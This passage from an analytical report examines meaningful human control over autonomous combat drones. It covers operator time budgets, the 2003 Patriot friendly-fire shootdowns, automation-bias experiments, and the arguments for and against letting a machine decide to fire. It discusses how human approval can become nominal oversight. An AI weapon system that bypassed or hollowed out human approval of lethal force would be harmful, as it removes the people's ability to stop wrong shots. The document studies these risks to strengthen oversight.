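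The directive is less clear about a drone that could select its own targets but is under orders not to. An autonomous weapon is one that "can" select and engage targets without further intervention, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended" to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The drone arguably meets both definitions. The Department of Defense also refers to intended use when it describes which systems need senior approval, so the classification probably depends on intended use. In that case, a change of orders could make a semi-autonomous drone autonomous without any change to its software, and an inspector who examined only the aircraft and its code could not tell which it was.

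## When a human's approval amounts to control

Approval gives a human control over the decision to fire only if that person would probably have refused a bad recommendation. Under the US directive, a pilot who approves a shot without looking has selected the target just as much as one who spends a minute checking it, but only the pilot who checks might have stopped the shot if the recommendation had been wrong.

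A human's approval amounts to control only if the human has enough time, information independent of the machine's advice, an understanding of that advice's limits, a workable alternative to firing, and the power to refuse. If even one of these is missing, the human may approve nearly every shot, whatever the evidence. A human who has them all can still be wrong, as the F-15 pilots were over Iraq in 1994.

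### Removing the conditions one at a time

Suppose a pilot in a crewed fighter oversees one drone, whose software has labelled a track hostile and requested permission to fire. The pilot has over a minute to answer, can see another aircraft's sensor data, and knows the software's common mistakes. The drone can still turn away safely, and it will not fire if the pilot refuses.

A pilot who has only five seconds to decide has no time to read the other aircraft's data or remember which mistakes the software tends to make, so the other conditions hardly matter.

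A pilot with more time but no second source might check the IFF display and see that the contact has not replied. If the software already used the missing reply to label the track, this check adds no information. The flagged track in the earlier example still has a 72 per cent chance of being hostile, although the pilot may feel more certain.

A pilot who doesn't understand the software's limits may misread what it displays, for example by mistaking a 0.9 probability of kill for the chance that the target is hostile. The pilot can't work out the reasons for a recommendation from the policy itself because, as Gorton and colleagues note, a neural network's rationale for its actions is implicit. Pilots therefore have to learn the software's limits from test results and training.

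The pilot has no real choice about firing if the drone has already flown so close to its target that turning away is more dangerous than shooting. Poor software design can also weaken the pilot's control. If the drone requests approval again five seconds after each refusal, the pilot has to keep refusing while doing everything else, and the drone will fire if the pilot gives in even once.

A pilot may be unable to refuse a shot even when the display has a "refuse" button. The radio link may be jammed, or the drone may treat silence as consent. A commander may have ordered pilots to approve every shot that the software rates above a certain score. In that case, the commander and the people who designed the score have largely made the decision, and the pilot only passes it on.

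### Four drones in 75 seconds

The time a pilot needs depends on what the pilot has to check and how many drones are requesting approval to fire. The following time budget is calculated from assumed values.

Suppose a drone and another aircraft are 80 km apart and closing at 530 metres per second, and the drone can turn away safely until the distance falls to 40 km. The distance falls that far in 40,000 / 530 ≈ 75 seconds. If one operator oversees four drones and receives a request for approval from each in that time, the operator has about 19 seconds per request.

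| What the operator has to do | Assumed time |
|---|---|
| Find the drone and its target on the display | 4 s |
| Check that the track still refers to the same aircraft | 3 s |
| See what evidence supports the "hostile" label and whether the IFF equipment is working | 5 s |
| Look for airliners and friendly aircraft near the target | 4 s |
| Ask a controller who the contact is, and hear the answer | 12 s |
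| Decide and reply to the drone | 2 s |

One full check takes 30 seconds, so four take two minutes. Without the call to the controller, each check takes 18 seconds, and all four take 72 seconds, which fits within the 75-second window. An operator in a hurry is therefore likely to skip the call, the only step that brings in someone else's knowledge. If the four targets fly in one formation, a single call might cover them all, but the total would still be 84 seconds, nine more than the window allows.

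The operator also has to handle the requests one at a time. If all four arrive together, the operator reaches the last one after about 57 seconds, when the aircraft are 30 km closer than when the drone sent it. The operator then has to judge a changed situation, with no time to check it again.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The Patriot crews were on the ground, but like a BVR pilot, they had to judge a target from a radar track and a few other signals.

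On 22 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and displayed it as flying straight at the battery. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply and fired in self-defence.

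The missing reply was a poor check on the computer, because the computer's criteria for a hostile missile already included it. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power with no warning to the pilots. A simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used might still have helped, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The board of inquiry thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the jet as friendly with that picture.

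The crew could also have waited. The board concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. One minute might have been enough for a crew with different training and a data link.

The US investigation put more weight on the aircraft's failed transponder. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to this failure and found that the crew had followed procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but counted the rules themselves among the causes.

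After this shootdown, commanders tried to add a human check, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades, writes in a personal capacity. Commanders kept the system in automatic mode but had crews put their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before a missile launched. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to "ready", intending only that they prepare to fire. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and the missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

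The officer had the authority to hold fire and had not decided to shoot. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure, so he did not understand what his order would do. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not stopped the missile after launch, which a Patriot crew can do. Hawley considered the recommendation unjustified and accused the board of hindsight bias. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a military investigation found that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures. The published summary did not specify which procedures.

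The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles caused damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The board described the Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, and called for more operator control.

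Hawley counts 11 engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft. More staff at the same screens might not have changed that. Breaking Defense quotes him as saying that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "de facto" fully automated.

### Experiments on automation bias

Accident reports can't show how common automation bias is, because investigators study the cases that went wrong. In an experiment, researchers can give all participants the same mixture of right and wrong advice and count how often participants follow it.

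The experiment closest to the identification problem in air combat is Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

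In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. The chance of following the AI's advice when it was wrong, estimated with a statistical model, was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

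The cadets also did better in the practice rounds, getting 77 per cent right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, about the same as guessing. The difference in automation bias remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores, trust in AI and several other factors. Military training could explain the difference, but so could the kind of people West Point admits or the three years between the two surveys.

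Kahn and her co-authors found under-reliance, which they call algorithm aversion, to be much more common than automation bias. They report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent. But these figures probably overstate the problem. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and AI advice appeared in 44 per cent of rounds, which should give about 520 trials with advice. The published result covers 516, nearly all of them, so it seems to include trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. The researchers count advice as followed only if the participant switched to it, so a cadet who was right, received correct advice and kept the same answer would count as having rejected it. They acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

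The cadets changed their answers after 6.5 per cent of AI recommendations and 6.1 per cent of human ones, a gap small enough to be due to chance. On this evidence, cadets are not especially inclined to defer to machines.

The civilians came from a larger survey of 9,000 adults. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used that survey in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* and found that people who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of changing an answer on AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. A changed answer could be right or wrong, so these percentages measure reliance on AI, not error. Participants also changed their answers more often when the task was harder.

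Neither experiment tested BVR pilots. The participants had a picture of the aircraft, could refuse advice without penalty and faced no danger. They also received wrong advice far more often than users of a well-tested system would. This matters because people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, according to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that Kahn and her co-authors cite. An operator who has seen 500 correct recommendations has less reason to examine the next one than a participant who has just seen several wrong ones.

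People in combat have also ignored correct data from a machine. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as an airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The official inquiry supports only the narrower claim that the crew overlooked correct altitude data. Kahn and her co-authors describe the Army's use of the Patriot as biased toward the system and the Navy's use of Aegis as biased toward the human. Either bias can lead to a mistaken shot, so training operators to be more suspicious of machines would not be enough.

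### Decision support and the pilots who would use it

Research on decision support for BVR pilots mostly measures the software. Dantas and colleagues (2021) tested how well their model predicted the outcome of simulated engagements. A model that predicts well can still make pilots' decisions worse, for example if they trust it in situations its training data did not cover.

In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026), three Brazilian fighter pilots, with an average of 933 flight hours, evaluated a language model that answers questions about tactics by looking up passages in a 1985 combat manual. The pilots found most of its answers adequate and gave its speed the highest rating. The researchers acknowledge that the panel was too small for statistical comparisons between models. The pilots rated answers to textbook questions, such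 as the advantages of a particular formation, so the trial does not show whether they would catch a bad recommendation to fire.

*Loyal Wingman Assessment* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2024) proposes a study in which military pilots would fly simulated combat alongside autonomous drones and rate how natural and comfortable the drones' behaviour feels. Comfort may help a formation fly together, but it is a doubtful measure of control, since a pilot who is comfortable with a drone may check it less. A test of control would also have to include cases in which a drone requests permission to fire at the wrong aircraft.

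### What could make approval more reliable

One remedy is to show the operator how uncertain the software is. A display could replace the word "hostile" with "72 per cent, no IFF reply, radar type unknown". This takes longer to read, and the percentage will be misleading if the designers assumed a different share of hostile aircraft than the real airspace contains.

The evidence for such displays is mixed. The West Point cadets changed their answers after 8.5 per cent of recommendations from an adviser described as extensively tested, and after 4.6 per cent from one described as still in testing. Kahn and her co-authors interpret this as well-calibrated trust, but the advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the "extensively tested" adviser did not deserve the extra trust. Cadets evidently respond to information about reliability, which helps only if it is accurate.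 A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which the researchers cite, found that overly simple or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

Romeo and Conti found more support for designs that make people verify the advice themselves. In BVR combat, this could mean requiring evidence that the classifier did not use, such as an infrared reading or another crew's identification. Such a check takes time and may require a second aircraft or a working data link, which an enemy can jam. The Tornado inquiry provides some support for this approach because the board concluded that a wider picture would have helped, but that was a judgment about one case and was not tested in a trial.

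Limiting the targets per operator would give operators enough time for these checks. With the assumed times above, an operator could fully check two requests in 75 seconds but not three. An air force with four drones would then need a second operator or have to accept that some drones would turn away without firing. The limit of two depends entirely on the assumed times, so an air force would have to measure how long real operators take, including when they are tired or under attack.

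Operators can also practice refusing to fire. Simulator sessions could include friendly jets with failed transponders, tracks that switch to another aircraft, and false missile alarms like the one that led to the loss of the F/A-18. These sessions would take training time and could make operators too reluctant to fire. The Tornado inquiry's findings support such training, since it listed the crew's lack of practice with false alarms among the causes of the accident. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit from training but can't prove one.

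Rehearsal does not solve the problem of staying alert. Hawley quotes an Army general's description of air defence as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Inserting false requests into routine watches could keep operators checking, but an operator might then assume a real request is a drill.

Logs of overrides would let reviewers compare what the machine recommended, what the operator saw, how long the operator took and what the target turned out to be. The logs would require storage and analysts, and if commanders used them mainly to assign blame, operators might choose whichever answer was easier to defend. Neither of the aircraft-identification experiments tested logs or limits on workload, so the arguments for both rely mainly on reasoning.

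Most of these remedies are hard to add late. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, and proposes certification before the government awards a contract. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that if software developers hear from military operators only in the final tests, it is too late to change the basic design, and the result is often a confusing interface. The second look introduced after the loss of the Tornado was a late change of this kind, and it relied on a launcher command that could also fire a missile.

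### Why a low refusal rate proves little

An air force might cite its records as evidence of control or the lack of it. If operators refuse only 2 per cent of the machine's recommendations, critics may call them rubber stamps, while the air force may reply that the recommendations are good. The refusal rate alone can't settle the argument. It equals

ew + (1 − e)g

where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, w is the share of wrong ones that the operator refuses, and g is the share of right ones that the operator refuses. Many combinations of these three numbers give the same rate. In the following invented cases, operators each receive 1,000 recommendations and refuse 20.

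| Operator | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones refused | Right ones refused | Wrong shots approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful operator, good software | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Operator who refuses at random, good software | 20 | About 0.4 | About 19.6 | About 20 |
| Trusting operator, poor software | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |

A high refusal rate is no better evidence of control, because an operator who distrusts the machine may refuse many good recommendations and still approve some bad ones.

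To tell these operators apart, reviewers need to know which recommendations were wrong. Combat records often lack this information, since nobody may ever find out whose aircraft flew away after a refusal. In a simulator, testers can plant wrong recommendations among right ones and measure w and g separately. If an operator catches all of 20 planted errors, testers can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the operator misses fewer than about 14 per cent of errors of that kind. The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as real ones, because an operator who refuses to fire at an airliner in the middle of an air corridor may still approve a shot at a friendly fighter with a failed transponder.

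## Arguments for and against letting the machine decide to fire

An operator with too little time or information may approve a wrong shot. An air force can respond by giving the operator more of both, or by letting the machine decide. According to Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026), Frank Kendall, the civilian head of the US Air Force from 2021 to 2025, thinks AI should choose whom to kill once it does so better than a person and its users can be confident of that.

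Supporters of letting the machine decide to fire cite speed, lost communications and accuracy. Opponents cite responsibility, unpredictability, escalation and dignity. The dispute is about the decision to fire because a machine that only evades missiles does not kill anyone.

### Speed

1. A machine decides faster than a human.
2. In air combat, the side that decides more slowly loses.
3. An air force cannot accept losing.
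4. Humans must therefore leave the decision to fire to machines.

Kendall made this argument in December 2023: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." According to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*, he would still allow humans to supervise, but expects them to lose if they try to intervene. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who opposes autonomous weapons, anticipated the argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). He expected that survival in air combat would often depend on decisions that humans could not make in time.

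Computers react faster than people, but much of the time before a shot goes into waiting for evidence, such as another radar fix or an answer from a controller, and faster software doesn't shorten that wait. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that machines can combine information from many sources far faster than people, but this saves time only after the information has arrived.

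Whether the slower side loses depends on what it is deciding. A missile 10 km away that closes at 1,000 metres per second arrives in ten seconds, so a pilot who takes three seconds to react loses almost a third of the time for evasion. The decision to fire usually allows more time. Suppose two aircraft, blue and red, fly toward each other at 300 metres per second each, and their missiles average 900 metres per second. Red fires at 60 km. Blue waits ten seconds for a human's approval and fires at 54 km. If neither turns, red's missile arrives 50 seconds after launch, and blue's arrives five seconds after red's. Blue could avoid that gap by requesting approval at 66 km. If blue first detects red at 100 km, it has 67 seconds to identify red before they are 60 km apart.

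Stealth aircraft can leave less time for a human check. If red first appears at 20 km and fires at once, its missile arrives in about 17 seconds, and a ten-second check uses more than half of that time. An operator with several drones can also run out of time at longer range, as the earlier time budget showed. The speed argument is therefore strong for late detections and crowded fights, but weak for an ordinary approach from long range.

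Kendall's flight in the X-62A in May 2024 does not settle whether the machine should decide to fire. KSL's *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader* reports that he came away willing to trust the AI with the decision to launch weapons. But the aircraft manoeuvred within 1,000 feet (300 metres) of another F-16, so the flight showed him how well the agent flew in close combat and did not test how well it would identify a distant target.

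The claim that an air force cannot accept losing is also based on what rivals may do. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, quote Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines but might have to reconsider if a competitor did. But if both sides delegate, neither gains an advantage in speed and both accept the added risk, which gives them a reason to agree on a ban. Neither could easily check the other's compliance, however, because a software change can remove the need for human approval without altering the aircraft.

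### Lost communications

1. An enemy will jam the link between a drone and its operator.
2. A drone that needs approval for each target can't fire without the link.
3. A drone that can't fire is useless.
4. Drones must therefore be able to choose targets and fire on their own.

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, puts communications first among the military pressures toward autonomy, although he favours a ban. Remotely piloted drones such as the Reaper exchange large amounts of data by satellite, and he expects communication satellites to be early targets in a major war.

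An agent that flies the aircraft itself needs much less data. A pilot in a nearby fighter can approve one track with a short radio message, and Altmann and Sauer note that a chain of line-of-sight links doesn't have to reveal an aircraft's location. But even a short link can fail if the fighter's crew has to keep radio silence or an enemy shoots the fighter down.

Approving particular tracks before the link fails would help, but not against an aircraft that appears later.

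A drone that holds fire can still carry sensors, draw enemy missiles away from crewed aircraft and come home to fight again. Sparrow's 2007 paper contains a better argument for autonomy, which is that an enemy could disable a whole robot force at once by cutting its links. If drones always hold fire without a link, an enemy can easily disarm them by jamming it.

But jamming can also deprive the drone of information it needs to identify a target. The cruiser Gettysburg kept losing its Link 16 data link before it fired on jets from its own carrier. A drone that has lost contact with its operator may also have lost the positions of friendly aircraft, so it would be choosing targets alone when it is most likely to make a mistake. Its own sensors would still work, and they may be enough over an empty sea, but not where friendly aircraft are returning from a mission.

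### Accuracy

1. Fear, anger and fatigue lead people to attack the wrong targets.
2. Machines can avoid these failings.
3. Whoever makes fewer wrong attacks should decide.
4. Machines should therefore decide once they make fewer wrong attacks than people.

Arkin argues that a machine does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. He also argues that it can avoid "scenario fulfillment", the human tendency to fit new information to existing beliefs, which he thinks contributed to the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655.

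Much of his evidence about people comes from ground wars, such as a 2006 US Army survey in which about 10 per cent of soldiers and Marines in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. That is weak evidence about BVR pilots. The Black Hawk shootdown also offers little support for his argument, since the F-15 pilots were under no threat. The Vincennes case is more relevant because its crew was in a fight and overlooked correct altitude data.

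Machines can learn self-preservation too. The default reward in B-ACE penalises being hit, so the agent learns to protect itself. Designers can reduce that penalty, as Arkin would want. But an operator on the ground isn't in danger either, so an air force can remove the fear of death without letting a machine decide to fire.

Sparrow objects to the claim that whoever makes fewer mistakes should decide whether to fire. He argues that a soldier who wrongly kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters can't excuse this by saying that others kill three. People owe each civilian a duty not to attack, and a better average doesn't cancel that duty. Arkin would answer that a better average means fewer deaths. If a machine would have spared the third civilian, insisting on a human decision gets that person killed. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he even suggests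 that using a machine that outperformed soldiers might be morally required.

Arkin also sets limits that his supporters sometimes leave out. He expected such machines "not soon and not easily", wanted them only in narrow situations alongside human fighters, and supported a moratorium until they met international standards. In a later exchange, he listed high-intensity war between states as a suitable use, which could cover BVR combat. His laboratory had tested only a prototype in simulation, so his claim that machines will do better remains a prediction.

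### Responsibility

Sparrow's 2007 argument begins with an aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its software has made no technical error, and a human who did the same would face trial for a war crime.

1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers can't fairly be blamed for choices they could neither predict nor control.
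3. The commander can't either, if the machine really chose the target.
4. The machine can't be blamed, because it can't suffer and so can't be punished.
5. It is therefore unethical to use such a machine in war.

Sparrow defends his starting point by saying that the least we owe an enemy we kill is that someone answers for the death, and that relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that sometimes no one is to blame for an individual accident, but he objects to a weapon that typically leaves no one to blame.

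Sparrow's argument about programmers has an exception for negligence. If a team trains an agent with no penalty for hitting neutral aircraft and the agent then shoots one down, the team's members share the blame because they could have foreseen this. If the makers disclose a weakness and a commander uses the weapon anyway, he accepts that responsibility passes to the people who sent it into battle. His argument therefore applies only when everyone took reasonable care and the machine still chose wrongly.

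Commanders already answer for shells that land in the wrong place, and Arkin would hold them responsible for autonomous weapons too, since the weapons aren't moral agents. Sparrow replies that a machine advertised as choosing its own targets is unlike a shell. He compares it to a child soldier, who can act independently but is too young to take the blame. The comparison fits the agents in BVR Sim or B-ACE poorly, because they maximise a reward that people wrote and have no purposes of their own. Sparrow conceded in 2016 that his argument probably depends on a richer idea of autonomy than the one he was then using. *Autonomous Killer Drones* (2016) rejects the argument, as does *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, which also denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle.

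Critics also dispute the claim that a machine can't be punished, for example in The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*. But punishing today's neural networks would achieve little, because retraining or deleting one wouldn't give a victim's family anyone to hold to account.

Even without Sparrow's philosophical problem, there would still be the practical problem of assigning responsibility. In Breaking Defense's *When AI makes a fatal mistake, who's to blame?* (2024), Kendall asks whether the user, the designer, the tester or someone in the chain of command should answer for an unlawful attack. States could settle this in law before they field the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other campaign groups warn that autonomous weapons would otherwise erode accountability.

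Requiring human approval does not guarantee that blame is assigned fairly. After a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy jet in 2003, an Army board recommended a reprimand for an officer who had not meant to fire. Sparrow asks whether a pilot who relied on an AI's wrong friend-or-foe symbol can be held responsible. If an operator has five seconds to approve a shot, requiring approval may mainly provide someone to blame.

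### Unpredictable policies

1. Nobody can predict what a learned policy will do in every situation.
2. To control a weapon, people must be able to predict its behaviour or correct it in time.
3. Nobody can correct an autonomous weapon before it fires.
4. Learned policies should therefore not fire on their own.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, says that controlling a system depends on being able to predict what it will do and correct it. The digital-rights group EFF (2018) called the reinforcement learning systems of its day particularly unpredictable and unsuited to complex real-world use. Agents have since flown real jets, so the EFF's judgment is dated, but the tests described earlier are far too few to rule out rare failures.

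Pilots are unpredictable too, and no air force demands to know every mistake a pilot might make. Scharre replies that copies of the same software make the same mistakes. Suppose ten aircraft meet similar contacts, and each has a 1 per cent chance of firing at the wrong one. With ten pilots who err independently, the chance of two or more wrong shots is about 0.4 per cent. With ten copies of a policy that share one flaw, the chance that all ten fire wrongly is 1 per cent. The average number of wrong shots is the same, but the copies are far more likely to fire many wrong shots at once.

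Fixed limits on area, time and number of missiles don't require anyone to understand the policy. In Scharre's worst case, a weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, which a drone with two missiles would do quickly. Such limits make an unpredictable policy more tolerable, especially if they apply to the whole group of drones. But a single shot can still do serious harm, as the loss of the Iranian airliner showed.

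Supervision would weaken the claim that nobody can correct the weapon only if the supervisor had time to act before launch. Kendall's argument about speed depends on the supervisor not having that time. An air force therefore can't claim that humans are too slow to intervene and also rely on supervision to address concerns about unpredictability.

### Escalation

1. When two automated forces meet, nobody can test beforehand how they will react to each other.
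2. They may react faster than people can intervene.
3. An unintended shot between rival states can start or widen a war.
4. A human should therefore decide before either force fires.

The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer hold this view. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* compares the danger to one in stock markets, where trading programs have reacted to one another with costly and unforeseen results. Exchanges can suspend trading when a price moves too fast, but Scharre points out in *Foreign Policy* (2018) that battlefields have no such mechanism, and he warns of a "flash war".

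A hypothetical border encounter shows how this could happen. Blue's agent is rewarded for keeping red in its radar's view, so it turns toward red. Red's agent classifies an aircraft pointing at it as a likely attacker and turns toward blue. Blue's software now rates red as more threatening, and one of the agents fires. Both agents behaved as their designers intended, and neither government wanted a fight. Self-play could not have revealed this outcome, because neither side had a copy of the other's software.

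BVR fights are slower than stock trading. These two aircraft might have had a minute or more before either needed to fire, which would have given a human time to notice that blue's turn had provoked red. That weakens the claim that people can't intervene, and it means that human approval would be a safeguard with little drawback. An air force could have its drones hold fire after the first shot until a human lets them resume. However, the rule would restrain only the side that adopted it, and that side might lose aircraft.

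Leaders who are more aware of the danger may also be more careful. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* raises this possibility for nuclear forces, whose commanders might limit their use of AI because of its risks. A lost drone also leaves no dead pilot to avenge. But Sparrow expects the absence of a pilot to increase the danger, since governments may send drones on riskier patrols in peacetime. Nobody has seen two forces of learned agents meet in a crisis, so the size of the effect is unknown.

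### Dignity

1. Even in war, people must treat their enemies as fellow human beings.
2. When a machine chooses whom to kill, no person has made that decision about the victim.
3. It therefore wrongs the victim, even if the attack is lawful and accurate.

Sparrow's 2016 version of the argument draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that anything one person does to another in war must be aimed at the other as a person. The view also has support inside the military. Scharre (2018) quotes General Paul Selva, a former vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who found the speed of AI compelling but thought it unreasonable to let robots decide whether to take a human life.

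This argument is hard to apply to BVR combat because a human pilot also fires at a track and knows nothing about the person inside the aircraft. Sparrow concedes a similar point about an officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 km away. He also concedes that a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon may be using it as a tool, in which case a person did decide to kill. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow, calls the difference between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory.

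Sparrow then appeals to convention. Mutilating a corpse causes no pain but is still wrong because it expresses contempt, and he thinks most people see killing by robot in the same way. He cites a survey that found strong public hostility to it. Conventions can be morally important, but they can also change. People who dislike the idea of robots killing human beings may also feel differently about one fighter aircraft shooting down another. The argument gives states a reason to ban these weapons while the public feels this way, but it does not show that a pilot killed by an autonomous drone is wronged more than one killed by a missile that another pilot fired.

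### Military targets away from civilians

Sparrow writes that telling military from non-military systems is "relatively straightforward" in air-to-air combat. That weakens his objections about civilian deaths, but friendly fighters are military aircraft too. A test that only ruled out civilian aircraft as targets would not have protected the Tornado or the jets near the Gettysburg.

| Argument | Target is a crewed enemy fighter | Target is an enemy drone |
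|---|---|---|
| Speed | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Lost communications | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Accuracy | Weaker, with only friendly crews left to protect | Same |
| Responsibility | Weaker, because the attack is normally lawful | Almost disappears |
| Unpredictability | Weaker, but friendly fire remains | Same |
| Escalation | Unchanged | Possibly weaker |
| Dignity | Unchanged | Disappears |

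The table assumes that someone knows no civilians are near. Few places over the Persian Gulf in 1988 would have qualified.

Sparrow adds that a machine may not recognise an enemy who has surrendered or is too badly damaged to fight. Beyond visual range, a pilot who sees only a radar track may not recognise this either, so the objection also applies to human decisions.

### A drone under attack without its operator

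Suppose a drone has lost its link to its operator, a missile is 15 seconds away, and an aircraft labelled hostile is in range. The drone should evade at once, because it would probably be destroyed if it waited for a human, and turning away endangers nobody else.

Firing is a separate choice, and it may not help the drone survive. A shot may force the attacker to stop supporting its missile, but the missile no longer needs that support once its seeker has found the drone.

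Suppose the values are the same as in the earlier examples: 1 for destroying an enemy, −9 for destroying a neutral aircraft, −0.25 for losing the drone and −3 for losing a crewed aircraft. Suppose also that the drone's shot has a 0.6 probability of hitting, and that the contact, if it is an enemy, launched the missile. When the shot protects an aircraft, it lowers the chance of losing that aircraft by 20 percentage points.

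| What the shot protects | Certainty needed that the contact is an enemy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% |
| The drone | 89% |
| A crewed aircraft the drone is escorting | 82% |

The chance to save the drone barely lowers how certain it must be of a target before firing. This agrees with Arkin's point that a machine can accept its own destruction when it is unsure of a target. His argument for autonomy is therefore a reason for this drone to hold fire. The incoming missile shows that an enemy is nearby, but not that this contact launched it.

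If the pilot approved an attack on a contact before the link failed, and the approval is still valid, the drone may fire. If only software labelled the contact hostile, no human has selected it, and saving a drone is too small a gain to justify an exception. The decision is harder when the drone is escorting a crewed aircraft, because a pilot may die if it holds fire. An air force that foresees this could have the pilot approve attacks on likely attackers in advance, but not on an aircraft that no one has yet detected.

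### A policy that errs half as often

Suppose that in 1,000 encounters with friendly or neutral aircraft, pilots wrongly fire at 20 and a learned policy wrongly fires at 10. Nobody can predict which ten aircraft the policy will fire at. Arkin's argument favours the policy because it attacks ten fewer aircraft. Sparrow doubts that a lower error rate is enough to fulfil what soldiers owe each civilian. Nobody could explain an attack to the victims' families beyond telling them how often the policy makes mistakes.

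The policy might not continue to make fewer errors than the pilots in a war. Suppose all ten of its errors came from one unusual kind of encounter, such as a certain pattern of failed transponder replies, and that it always errs in such encounters. If enemy jamming makes that pattern three times as common, the policy wrongly fires at 30 aircraft, while the pilots, if the pattern doesn't affect them, still wrongly fire at 20. An enemy has a strong reason to look for such errors, which the policy's owners may not be able to predict.

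An air force can require both the policy and a pilot to agree before firing a missile. If their errors are independent, the pilot catches all but 2 per cent of the policy's ten mistakes per 1,000 encounters, leaving 0.2 wrong shots. Even a pilot who approves nine of the ten mistakes stops one. Mistakes that no human would make are the easiest for a human to catch, so the policy's strange errors are a reason to keep requiring the pilot's approval.

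Requiring the policy and the pilot to agree takes time and lets some enemies escape attack. If each would fire at 95 per cent of real enemies, they would agree on only about 90 per cent. When there is time to ask the pilot, that is a small loss compared with attacking ten friendly or neutral aircraft. When there is no time or no link, the air force has to choose between letting the policy decide and holding fire, so how the policy compares with pilots no longer matters. An error rate of 1 per cent might then be acceptable for a few missiles in an area closed to other traffic, where an enemy has little chance to exploit a weakness. The case for holding fire is much stronger near an air route or a returning friendly formation, even though the policy did better than pilots in the trial.

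## Meaningful human control in the international debate

Many governments and campaigners want a common rule on when a drone may choose its own targets and when it must hold fire, rather than leaving each air force to decide. The best-known proposal is that people must keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that take decisions by consensus. In September 2026, their experts agreed on a description of these weapons and some principles for controlling them. The parties still disagree about whether new rules should be legally binding.

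### Where the phrase came from

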